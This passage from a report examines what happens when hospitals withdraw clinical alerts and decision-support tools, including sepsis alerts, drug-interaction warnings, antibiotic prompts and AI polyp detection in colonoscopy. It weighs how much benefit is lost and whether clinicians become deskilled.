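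The ceiling also doesn't apply to every hospital that uses an Epic model. Epic objected that the study left out the fine-tuning that hospitals should do before they go live, and the second version of the model is more accurate. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, covers 14,254 hospital stays after one health system made its Epic model visible to clinicians. Of these stays, 1.21% ended in death, compared with the 1.82% expected from earlier patients, or about 87 fewer deaths in four months. Switching the model off would do great harm if it had prevented all of those deaths, but that is hard to believe. Long stays, antibiotic use and sepsis itself also became less common in the same months, as one would expect if the health system were simply admitting healthier patients.

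### Fewer drug warnings at Johns Hopkins Bayview

Unlike Michigan, which paused its alert in an emergency, Johns Hopkins Bayview, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, planned to remove some of its drug-interaction warnings permanently. Its ordering software interrupted doctors when a new drug might interact with one the patient was already taking. Doctors ignored nearly all of these warnings, and on January 22, 2014 the hospital switched off those of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. Like the penicillin warning at Kaiser, these were fixed rules and not predictive alerts.

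*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after these alerts were removed. The share of medication orders that triggered any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Doctors accepted a warning by erasing the order, which they did for 5.3% of orders with warnings before the removal and 7.4% after. The researchers also looked at orders that triggered only one warning, to get a clearer view of each type.

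| Type of warning | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

Doctors' acceptance rate for interaction warnings nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, after the hospital dropped intermediate warnings and kept severe ones. Doctors may have paid more attention because they had fewer warnings to read, but the researchers acknowledge that the whole increase could have come from dropping the warnings doctors accepted least. The hospital's data did not distinguish intermediate from severe warnings in the earlier period. Suppose 4,461 of the earlier warnings were severe and doctors accepted 3.9% of those, the same rate as later. The recorded overall rate of 2.1% would then mean they accepted about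 1.5% of the intermediate ones.

The other two rows are a better test of attention, because the hospital did not change those warnings. Acceptance of duplicate warnings stayed the same and acceptance of allergy warnings fell slightly, although the hospital had hoped that acceptance would rise. The fall might reflect a different mix of orders, since some orders that used to trigger two warnings now triggered only one.

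Doctors erased 223 fewer orders after a single interaction warning than before the change. Some of those orders were presumably dangerous, and doctors would have let them through without a warning. Doctors may have erased others and then entered them again, which the software did not track. A warning that a doctor overrides can also help if it leads to closer monitoring. The researchers did not measure adverse drug events or any other patient outcome, so they could not tell whether removing the warnings hurt anyone. The study does show that a hospital can remove a large class of warnings without making doctors noticeably more attentive to the rest.

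### Held medications at Iowa

The University of Iowa's hospital had an alert for patients with at least two medications on hold for more than 48 hours. A doctor might stop a blood thinner before an operation, for example, and forget to restart it. The hospital kept the alert but stopped it from interrupting people. According to *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025), clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 in six months to 305, so for most purposes the change amounted to removing it.

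Almost nothing else changed. Among medications on hold for more than 48 hours, the median hold lasted 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Staff did not report more safety events involving held medications.

This is fairly good evidence that the interruptions had not been getting drugs restarted sooner, but weaker evidence that the change was safe. The danger is to the few patients whose essential drug nobody restarts, who have very little effect on a median. Safety reports might miss them too, because staff who have forgotten about a held drug won't report it. The study did not compare strokes, clots or deaths, the harms to worry about if a blood thinner stays on hold.

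### Replacing one alert with another

Hospitals often replace an alert with something new, which can hide the effect of removing it. At the University of Rochester's hospitals, an interruptive alert that fired about 8,200 times a week prompted staff to order infection precautions for patients with possible COVID-19. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how the hospitals first narrowed the alert in February 2023, so that it required two symptoms instead of one. In late March they removed it from acute care and changed the COVID-19 test order form to add the precautions automatically if a doctor marked the patient as having symptoms.

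The share of admitted patients with symptoms who had precautions ordered was 23% under the original alert, 14% after it was narrowed and 61% with the new form. The fall to 14% suggests that the original alert, though annoying, had been prompting some of the orders. COVID-19 was also becoming less of a worry over these months, which could account for part of the fall. If the hospitals had removed the alert and added nothing, the share might have stayed at 14% or dropped further. The new form worked well, but the rise from 23% to 61% is not evidence about the effect of having no alert.

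The same problem arises with sepsis models. Wong and colleagues studied hospitals that switched from one Epic model to another. The hospitals changed only the model that triggered the alerts and kept the rest of the workflow, so their patients were never without alerts. The new model was more accurate: 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old model. Yet the rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its historical level at every site.

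In the invented hospital from earlier, 10% of patients die without an alert and 9% with one. If the hospital replaces its alert with an equally good one, the death rate stays at 9%. If another hospital replaces one useless alert with another, its death rate doesn't change either. The two replacements look identical, but switching off the alert entirely would lead to ten more deaths per 1,000 patients at the first hospital and no more at the second. A replacement can even seem harmful when the new alert is better than none. If the first hospital's new alert prevents five deaths per 1,000 patients instead of ten, the death rate rises from 9% to 9.5%, but it would be 10% with no alert.

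Some deployed alerts may be useless. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the Epic model in two county emergency departments. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes, and only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. A department that replaced an alert like this with one just as late would probably see no change in deaths, but that result would not show what a good alert could do.

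Replacing one alert with another also doesn't show how much staff depend on alerts. Nurses who are used to waiting for an alert can keep doing so, and managers have no reason to bring back a screening round, so any skills or habits the staff have lost stay hidden.

These comparisons lack a group of patients with no alert, but a randomised trial at NewYork-Presbyterian includes one. According to PlainTrial, a website that lists clinical trials, the trial has four groups of emergency patients, for whom the software alerts the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. The alerts follow a simple rule based on signs of inflammation, and the main outcome is how quickly patients receive treatment for sepsis. The trial began in November 2023 with a target of 25,668 patients, and its results do not appear to have been published.

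## What do controlled studies of withdrawal show?

A few studies followed the same people before, during and after they had decision support, often alongside others who never had it or who kept it. The studies cover abdominal pain, antibiotics, overtesting and diabetes, but not sepsis, and most measure what doctors did rather than whether patients died. Still, they come closer to measuring all three rates than the hospitals that paused or retired alerts did.

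One number makes the studies easier to compare:

share of gain lost = (M_off − M_on) / (M_never − M_on)

This share is the withdrawal loss divided by the lost benefit. In the earlier hypothetical hospital, where the alert cut the death rate from 10% to 9%, the share is 50% if the rate after removal is 9.5%, and 200% if it is 11%. Anything above 100% is dependence harm. The formula also works for rates that should rise, such as diagnostic accuracy, because both differences change sign. It is of little use if the alert barely worked, because the denominator is then close to zero.

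### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In the early 1970s, surgeons in Leeds tested a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. Doctors entered a patient's symptoms and signs, and the program used Bayes's theorem to calculate the most likely diagnosis. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have appendicitis, and 70% of those patients and 20% of the others are tender in the lower right abdomen. Then 14 patients with appendicitis and 16 without it are tender, so tenderness raises the probability of appendicitis from 20% to 47%. The program did this kind of calculation with many findings at once.

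De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 on 552 patients. The program diagnosed 91.5% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% for the most senior clinician to see each patient. The clinicians also improved during the trial. The share of appendices that burst before surgeons could remove them fell from 36% to 4%. Operations that found nothing wrong also became much rarer, so the fall was not simply a result of operating on everyone with a sore abdomen. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates moved back towards their earlier levels. In a 1975 study from Leeds, clinicians' accuracy similarly rose from 73% to 84% and then reverted.

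If the earlier rate of 36% stands in for M_never, most of what patients lost when the trial closed was the benefit of the program. Nothing suggests that the surgeons did worse afterwards than before they had the program. But the trial compared the clinicians with the computer, not patients who had the program with patients who didn't, so the appendix figures are only a before-and-after comparison.

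The Leeds figures probably also rest on few patients. In a later study of eight hospitals, about one in eight patients with abdominal pain had appendicitis. At that rate, the Leeds trial would have had about 70 cases, and the 4% could be a single burst appendix among the last 25. In the eight hospitals, which had 2,090 cases of appendicitis, the rate of burst appendixes fell less, from 23.7% to 11.5%.

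### Was it the computer?

It is debatable what the surgeons lost in August 1972. Sutton (1989) accepted in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that patients did better after hospitals introduced the program, but he did not credit its diagnoses. He thought much of the effect came from the structured forms on which doctors recorded their findings, and some from feedback on how often they were right. He argued that the program was less accurate than the clinicians.

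*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the clinicians were right in 65%. Both versions were far below the 91.5% in Leeds. A program less accurate than doctors could still help if it caught mistakes they tended to miss, but this result makes the forms and the feedback look more important.

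Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) had already tried to separate the effects of forms, computers and feedback in the eight-hospital study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*. They divided 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into groups with different combinations of the three. Before the study, the first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis 45.7% of the time. The figure was 56.7% with forms alone and 64.8% with forms and computers. Where doctors also had feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68%. A regression analysis estimated that the forms and the computers contributed about equally.

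So Sutton was probably right about the forms and too dismissive of the computer, although de Dombal co-wrote the study and had reason to hope his program would do well. Doctors may also take more care when they know researchers are checking their diagnoses, and that effect would end with the trial.

A hospital that withdraws an alert may not need to remove everything that came with it. Forms alone accounted for 11 of the 19 points gained with forms and computers together, so a hospital that switched off the computer and kept the forms might have kept more than half of the improvement. This is a guess, because Adams and colleagues never took the computers away. In Leeds, the whole arrangement seems to have ended at once.

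### Reminders that changed hands

The Leeds figures can't separate the effect of ending the program from the effects of anything else that changed in 1972, but a crossover trial can isolate the effect of withdrawal. *Protocol-based computer reminders* (McDonald, 1976) reports an early crossover trial with nine doctors at an outpatient clinic. A computer checked patients' records against 390 protocols and suggested what to do. For example, if a patient was taking a diuretic, which can lower potassium, the computer reminded the doctor to measure the patient's potassium.

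According to the commentary *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, one group of doctors received reminders for about two months while the other went without, and then the groups swapped. The doctors acted on 51% of 327 events with reminders and 22% of 385 events without them.

M_never is measured in the doctors who had not yet received reminders, and M_off in those who had just lost them. McDonald found no significant effect of the order in which doctors worked with and without reminders, so the best estimate is that the doctors' whole gain disappeared when the reminders were withdrawn, but they did no worse than if they had never had them.

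That estimate is imprecise. If the 385 events were split evenly between doctors who had yet to receive reminders and doctors who had lost them, the difference between the two groups would, by a rough calculation, have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because there were only nine doctors and each doctor's decisions resemble one another. The trial rules out harm from dependence as large as the reminders' 29-point benefit, but not harm of a few points. Two months may also be too short for anyone to lose a skill.

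McDonald suspected that many of the errors came from human limits in processing data, not from faults that doctors could correct. A busy doctor may know that diuretics can lower potassium but not notice that a patient's last test was 14 months ago. If so, doctors would learn little from a reminder, and their performance should fall back as soon as it stops.

*Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, 1980), a later study, found a similar gap. The average doctor responded to 19.8% of events in control periods and 38.4% with reminders. Some doctors wrote strong objections on the computer's reports. The reminders recommended measuring potassium every year in everyone on these diuretics, while some doctors thought this necessary only for patients with symptoms or those taking the heart drug digitalis. Responses to reminders are therefore an imperfect measure of good care, and losing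 a reminder that a sensible doctor would have ignored may not harm the patient.

### After the antibiotic prompts stopped

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, though they rarely help. A trial in Boston and Los Angeles tested three ways of discouraging this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices. One was a prompt in the patient's record that suggested other treatments. Another required clinicians to type a justification for the antibiotic. The third was a monthly email comparing a clinician's unnecessary prescribing with that of the clinicians who did it least. All three ran for 18 months, and Linder and colleagues tracked prescribing for 12 months after they ended.

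CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that in the control practices, which had none of the three interventions, the rate of unnecessary prescribing fell from 14.2% to 11.8% over the follow-up year. The rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% after the demand for a justification stopped, from 7.4% to 8.8% after the suggestions stopped, and from 4.8% to 6.3% after the emails stopped. At the end of the year, only the email group still had a significantly lower rate than the controls.

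The improvement among the controls matters for working out how much was lost. At the end of the trial, clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions were 8.1 points below the controls, and a year later they were 1.6 points below. If the original gap would have lasted had the prompts stayed on, they lost 80% of the gain. If their rate was already about as low as it could go and would have stayed at 6.1%, they lost 72%. For the emails, the same two assumptions give 41% and 21%. (The suggestions had not beaten the controls significantly even while they were on, so their share means little.)

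None of the three groups finished worse than the controls, so there is no sign here that dependence caused harm. Linder and colleagues suggested that the effect of the emails lasted better because clinicians would quickly notice when a prompt disappeared from the record, and because comparison with peers may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. The participants were volunteers, so they may have been more inclined than most clinicians to see themselves that way.

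The effects of feedback have not always lasted as well. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices that received a teaching session and peer comparisons. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended, so the practices lost 48% of their improvement. The study compared practices only with their own past, and prescribing may have been changing anyway.

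### A prompt that ended for one class of drug

Doctors at the Veterans Affairs health system in Maryland saw a more demanding prompt when they tried to order either of two antibiotics for a respiratory infection. The software displayed questions about the diagnosis and led them to a prescription if the guidelines supported one. Doctors could bypass it by typing in another reason or choosing a different antibiotic.

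One of the two drugs, gatifloxacin, left the market in May 2006 because it disturbed patients' blood sugar. Moxifloxacin, another drug in the same class (fluoroquinolones), replaced it. Gifford, Vaeth and colleagues explain in *Decision support during electronic prescription to stem antibiotic overuse* (2017) that the health system did not add the prompt to moxifloxacin because it wanted to see whether doctors had absorbed the guidelines after three and a half years. The prompt stayed on for azithromycin, the other original drug. The table gives the share of prescriptions that followed the guidelines.

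| Antibiotic | Prompt | Before May 2006 | After May 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoroquinolones | On, then off | 39 of 44 (88.6%) | 59 of 115 (51.3%) |
| Azithromycin | On throughout | 49 of 69 (71.0%) | 32 of 61 (52.5%) |
| All others | Never on | 44 of 268 (16.4%) | 62 of 478 (13.0%) |

Gifford and colleagues conclude that adherence fell because the prompt was removed, since neither comparison group changed significantly. The azithromycin result weakens that conclusion. Adherence for azithromycin fell by 18.5 points with the prompt still in place, and a simple chi-squared test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would usually count as significant. Subtracting those 18.5 points from the fluoroquinolones' fall of 37.3 leaves 18.8, with a rough 95% interval of about −2 to 40. Removing the prompt probably did harm prescribing, but perhaps by only half of the 37.3-point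 fall.

The study counted every antibiotic for pneumonia as justified, and doctors often choose fluoroquinolones for pneumonia, so fluoroquinolone prescriptions might have followed the guidelines half the time even if nobody had ever installed a prompt. The bottom row is therefore an unreliable estimate of M_never, and the large difference between 51.3% and 13.0% doesn't show that doctors kept much of what they had learned.

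National prescribing is a better comparison. While the prompt was on, Maryland's doctors prescribed fluoroquinolones less than Veterans Affairs doctors did nationally. After it ended, their prescribing rose to the national level, even though national prescribing was falling. Prescribing appears to have returned to what it would have been without the prompt, with little of the reduction retained and no overshoot.

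The doctors may also have been avoiding the prompt that remained. Among the antibiotic visits the researchers reviewed, azithromycin's share fell from 18% to 9%, while the fluoroquinolones' share rose from 12% to 18%. A doctor who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic without answering questions could now choose moxifloxacin. Removing one alert from a set can therefore have an effect that removing them all would not.

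### Overtesting in older patients

In the largest randomised study in this group, *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce unnecessary testing and treatment of older patients. They assigned 60 practices in and around Chicago to a short online course, with or without alerts. One alert appeared when a doctor ordered a PSA test for prostate cancer for a man aged 76 or over, and another when a doctor ordered a urine test for a woman aged 65 or over without a specific reason. A third was for patients aged 75 or over whose diabetes drugs were keeping their blood sugar lower than necessary.

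The wording stressed the harm the test or drug could do, and for PSA it told doctors that most of their colleagues rarely ordered the test at that age. A doctor who went ahead with either test had to give a reason, which appeared in the patient's chart. If the doctor left it blank, the chart recorded that the doctor had given no justification. The researchers switched everything off on March 1, 2022, after 18 months, and followed the practices for another year.

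While the alerts were on, PSA testing fell from 32.0 to 28.5 per 100 eligible men in the practices that had them and rose from 28.2 to 32.4 in the control practices. After adjustment, the alerts reduced testing by 8.7 tests per 100 men. A study without controls would have found less than half that reduction, because it would have missed the rise that the alerts prevented.

About half of that gain disappeared in the following year. ACDIS's *Reducing overtreatment in geriatric patients may take sustained effort, research shows* reports that when the trial ended, PSA testing rates were 21% in the alert group and 31.6% in the control group. A year later, the alert group's rate had risen to 26.2%. These figures are lower than the raw rates, probably because they come from a statistical model. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025)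 reports no such increase in the control group, so the alert group lost 5.2 points of its 10.6-point gain, or 49%.

The eventual loss may be larger. During the trial, Persell and colleagues measured each rate over the preceding 12 months. If the follow-up rate was measured the same way, 26.2% is an average for the first year without alerts. If the rate rose steadily during that year, it was above 26.2% by the end, and these figures don't show whether it kept rising afterward.

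Of the other two alerts, the one for diabetes had achieved little, with 14.2% of patients overtreated compared with 15.6% of controls. A year after it was withdrawn, the two groups were indistinguishable. Removing it may have had a benefit, because the trial had found a small increase in badly controlled blood sugar among patients who had the alert. The improvement from the urine test alert lasted the whole year with no meaningful change.

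It isn't clear why doctors kept one habit and dropped another, when both alerts had required a written reason. Part of the explanation may be how the study measured unnecessary testing. It counted a urine test as unnecessary if the records held no code for a symptom or other reason, so a doctor's results could improve if he or she recorded the reason and ordered the same tests. Persell and colleagues acknowledge this, though total urine testing did fall slightly. The lasting change may mostly have been better record-keeping, which takes a doctor seconds and doesn't upset anyone.

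PSA testing is different because patients ask for it. In a Medscape interview quoted by ACDIS, Persell said that doctors may know the recommendation and still see no harm in giving patients the test they want. The alert gave doctors a reason to refuse at the moment of decision, and without it, even those who have learned the rule may give in. HealthDay reports that the researchers advise leaving such alerts on or showing them less often to reduce fatigue.

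### When patients lose their own alarm

Unlike the trials described so far, MOBILE randomly assigned people to keep or lose something they were already using. It studied adults with type 2 diabetes who used a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that takes a reading every few minutes and can sound an alarm when glucose is too high or too low. After eight months, one group kept the monitor and the other went back to pricking their fingers to check their glucose.

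Among those who stopped using the monitor, glucose had been in the target range 38% of the time before they got it and 62% of the time with it. Six months after they stopped, the figure was 50%, so they had lost half of the 24 percentage points they had gained.

The comparison with those who kept the monitor is less clear. That group started at 44%, rose to 56% and finished at 57%. By chance, the people chosen to stop had started lower and improved more, so some of their later fall was probably regression to the mean. After adjustment, they finished 6 points lower than the group that kept the monitor, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 4 points higher. Half is therefore a reasonable guess at the share of the improvement lost, but the trial was too small to be sure that stopping did any harm.

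Like a sepsis alert, a glucose monitor runs continuously, signals when a number crosses a threshold, and helps only if someone responds. Most of the differences favour the monitor's users, so a ward would probably retain less benefit after losing its alert. The monitor's users see their own readings all day and can learn that a certain breakfast raises their glucose, which is still useful to know after the sensor comes off. A nurse gets occasional alerts about patients who will soon go home and may never find out which alerts were right. The monitor's users also went back to another way of measuring glucose, while a ward that loses its alert may have no other way to measure what the alert tracked.

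### How much was lost

In the table, "without" is the control group's rate, or the rate before the intervention if there was no control group. The ranges for the antibiotic trial reflect the two assumptions about what would have happened if the intervention had continued.

| What people lost | Measure | Without | On | Off | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic reminders | Events acted on | 22% | 51% | 22% | About 100% |
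| Leeds program | Burst appendices | 36% | 4% | Back towards 36% | Not known |
| Leeds program | Correct diagnoses | 73% | 84% | Reverted | Most or all |
| Demand to justify antibiotics | Unnecessary prescriptions | 11.8% | 6.1% | 10.2% | 72–80% |
| Emails comparing peers | Unnecessary prescriptions | 11.8% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 21–41% |
| Teaching and feedback | Visits with antibiotics | 35.2% | 23.0% | 28.9% | 48% |
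| Fluoroquinolone prompt | Guidelines followed | Not known | 88.6% | 51.3% | Not known |
| PSA alert | Men tested | 31.6% | 21.0% | 26.2% | 49% |
| Diabetes alert | Patients overtreated | 15.6% | 14.2% | Same as controls | About 100% |
| Urine test alert | Tests without a recorded reason | 24.9% | 24.2% | Little change | Little or none |
| Glucose monitor | Time in target range | 38% | 62% | 50% | 50% |

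(The reminder trial pooled its periods without reminders, so 22% appears twice. The urine figures are raw rates, which understate the alert's effect because the group that got it started out at 33.7% and the controls at 27.3%.)

None of the studies in the table clearly shows people ending up worse than if they had never had the help, though a study of colonoscopy has raised that possibility. But most of these studies were unlikely to detect harm from dependence even if it existed. An alert that discourages a needless PSA test doesn't take over anyone's job, so it gives nurses no reason to stop a round or managers to cut a post. People also knew that the prompts had gone. The trial of clinic reminders is the best test, since doctors could have started relying on the computer to keep track of potassium, but it gave nine doctors only a couple of months to do so.

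Longer use did not clearly make the benefit last. The Maryland doctors had their prompt for three and a half years, and their prescribing still drifted back to the national pattern. Knowing the rule wasn't enough either, since it is easy to remember that a man of 80 rarely needs a PSA test. The gains that lasted best came from a habit that was easy to continue and from emails comparing clinicians with their peers. The difference between forms and computers in the abdominal pain study suggests that keeping the routine around a tool could also preserve some of its benefit.

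A sepsis alert is more like the clinic reminders than the emails. It gives a nurse information about one patient at one moment, with no general rule to remember afterwards. If a hospital switches off an alert that works and changes nothing else, it will probably lose most of the benefit, perhaps within weeks. A hospital that keeps a bedside huddle or a regular screening round might lose less.

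## Can an alert leave people worse at the task than before it arrived?

The best-known evidence that an alert can make people worse at a task comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

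Several companies sell AI systems that analyse the video during a colonoscopy and mark possible growths on the screen. Like a sepsis alert, the mark prompts someone to look again at something easy to miss. Colonoscopy is easier to study than sepsis because doctors do many colonoscopies, and each has a result that researchers can count.

### Polish doctors on their days without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced one of these systems in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the system came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first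 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. If the AI caused the whole fall, then within a few months it made doctors with decades of experience about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma.

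On the days with AI, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). Detection is a rate that should be high, so the signs in the identity change:

M_on − M_off = (M_on − M_never) + (M_never − M_off)

25.3 − 22.4 = (25.3 − 28.4) + (28.4 − 22.4)

2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0

The withdrawal loss is 2.9 points, the lost benefit is minus 3.1 and the dependence harm is 6.0. Taken literally, these figures mean that the doctors did worse with AI than they had before they got it. Some commentary has overlooked this. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique says the study showed that AI can boost detection while it is on. Detection with AI was higher only than on the same doctors' unassisted days after AI was introduced.

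A negative benefit is a reason to doubt the baseline. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If AI helped the Polish doctors at all, they should have found adenomas in more than 28.4% of patients on AI days, but they didn't. Either relying on AI made them worse even while it was running, or something else lowered detection that winter. If something else lowered it, 28.4% is too high a value for M_never, and the dependence harm is smaller than 6.0 points.

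| M_never that winter | Lost benefit | Dependence harm |
|---|---|---|
| 28.4% | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| 25.3% | 0 | 2.9 |
| 22.4% | 2.9 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the same 2.9 points. To tell which row is right, the study would have needed similar doctors who never had the AI. Even the 2.9 is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of −1.5 to 7.5.

### What else changed that winter

The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first three-month period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

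This objection is probably weaker than it looks. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than that count did.

But the suspension creates another problem, because patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the median age was three years lower, and younger patients have fewer. The researchers could adjust for sex and age, but not well for why patients had come, which was unknown for 37% of them. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains, and points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects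 how much they find.

The fall also varied greatly between centres. The later figures in this table come from subtracting the published earlier counts from the published totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
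| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the fall is 4.5 points, with a rough 95% interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. The result also depends heavily on the five female doctors, who account for about two thirds of the shortfall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with low rates had less room to get worse. They also acknowledge that the large falls at other centres could be regression to the mean, as would happen if Centre 3 had had an unusually good autumn.

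It is also unclear how much the fall matters for patients. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. Any additional growths they missed were mostly the less dangerous ones, though the numbers are too small to rule out a serious effect.

### The letters and the reply

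The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had reallocated their skills instead of losing them. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish figures show little sign of a gain elsewhere. Exposing more of the lining should reveal more adenomas, yet detection was below its old level even with AI on.

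Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was marking it, and inferred that doctors wait for the marks instead of searching systematically. They also pointed out that Budzyń and colleagues had left sessile serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous growth, out of their detection rate.

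In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine". They also repeated a bolder suggestion from the original study, that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If the doctors in a trial use AI for half their patients, their performance on the other half may be worse than if they had never used it. Such a trial would measure M_on − M_off instead of the intended M_on − M_never. Zhou finds this hard to accept without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

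The same bias could affect a sepsis trial that assigns patients on the same ward to live or silent alerts, because the same nurses look after both groups. The 1,123-patient trial at an American teaching hospital had this design and found no benefit from the live alert, even though the alert would have looked better than it was if nurses had become less vigilant about patients with silent alerts.

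### After the AI was gone

The Polish doctors were never without AI for more than short periods. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied its complete removal in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. Before the study, six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

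| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Adjusted odds ratio, after v before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group was significantly worse after removal than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a fall of much more than five points. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but its own interval is wide, and a rough calculation suggests the difference between the two studies could still be due to chance (p about 0.07).

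Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. This is possible, but the Norwegian study can't confirm it because its doctors did no unassisted examinations during the AI phase. A simpler explanation is that the Polish fall came mostly from a change in patients.

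The Norwegian study is also a weaker test of dependence than its size suggests. AI did not help the experienced doctors, and some doctors found its sounds disturbing, so they may never have relied on it. The outcome excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which a slightly less attentive doctor would be most likely to miss.

The less experienced doctors did benefit, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of their gain remained in the last phase, as with McDonald's clinic reminders. Their raw rates show more than half of the gain remaining, but patients in that phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which doctors found fewer polyps.

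These doctors' detection rate before AI may also be too low a baseline. On average, their examinations in the last phase took place 17 months later than those in the first. If they would have improved over that time without AI, an unchanged rate would hide some harm from dependence on it. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, which makes this less likely, but three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

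### Contrary results from Japan and from training

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors alternated between working with and without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. In 2,356 examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others neither improved nor got worse.

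This study followed doctors for much longer than the Polish one, and they used AI throughout, so it counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without AI makes people worse. But doctors can also improve over three years for other reasons. The study had no group who never used AI, so it can't show that the doctors improved as much as they would have without it.

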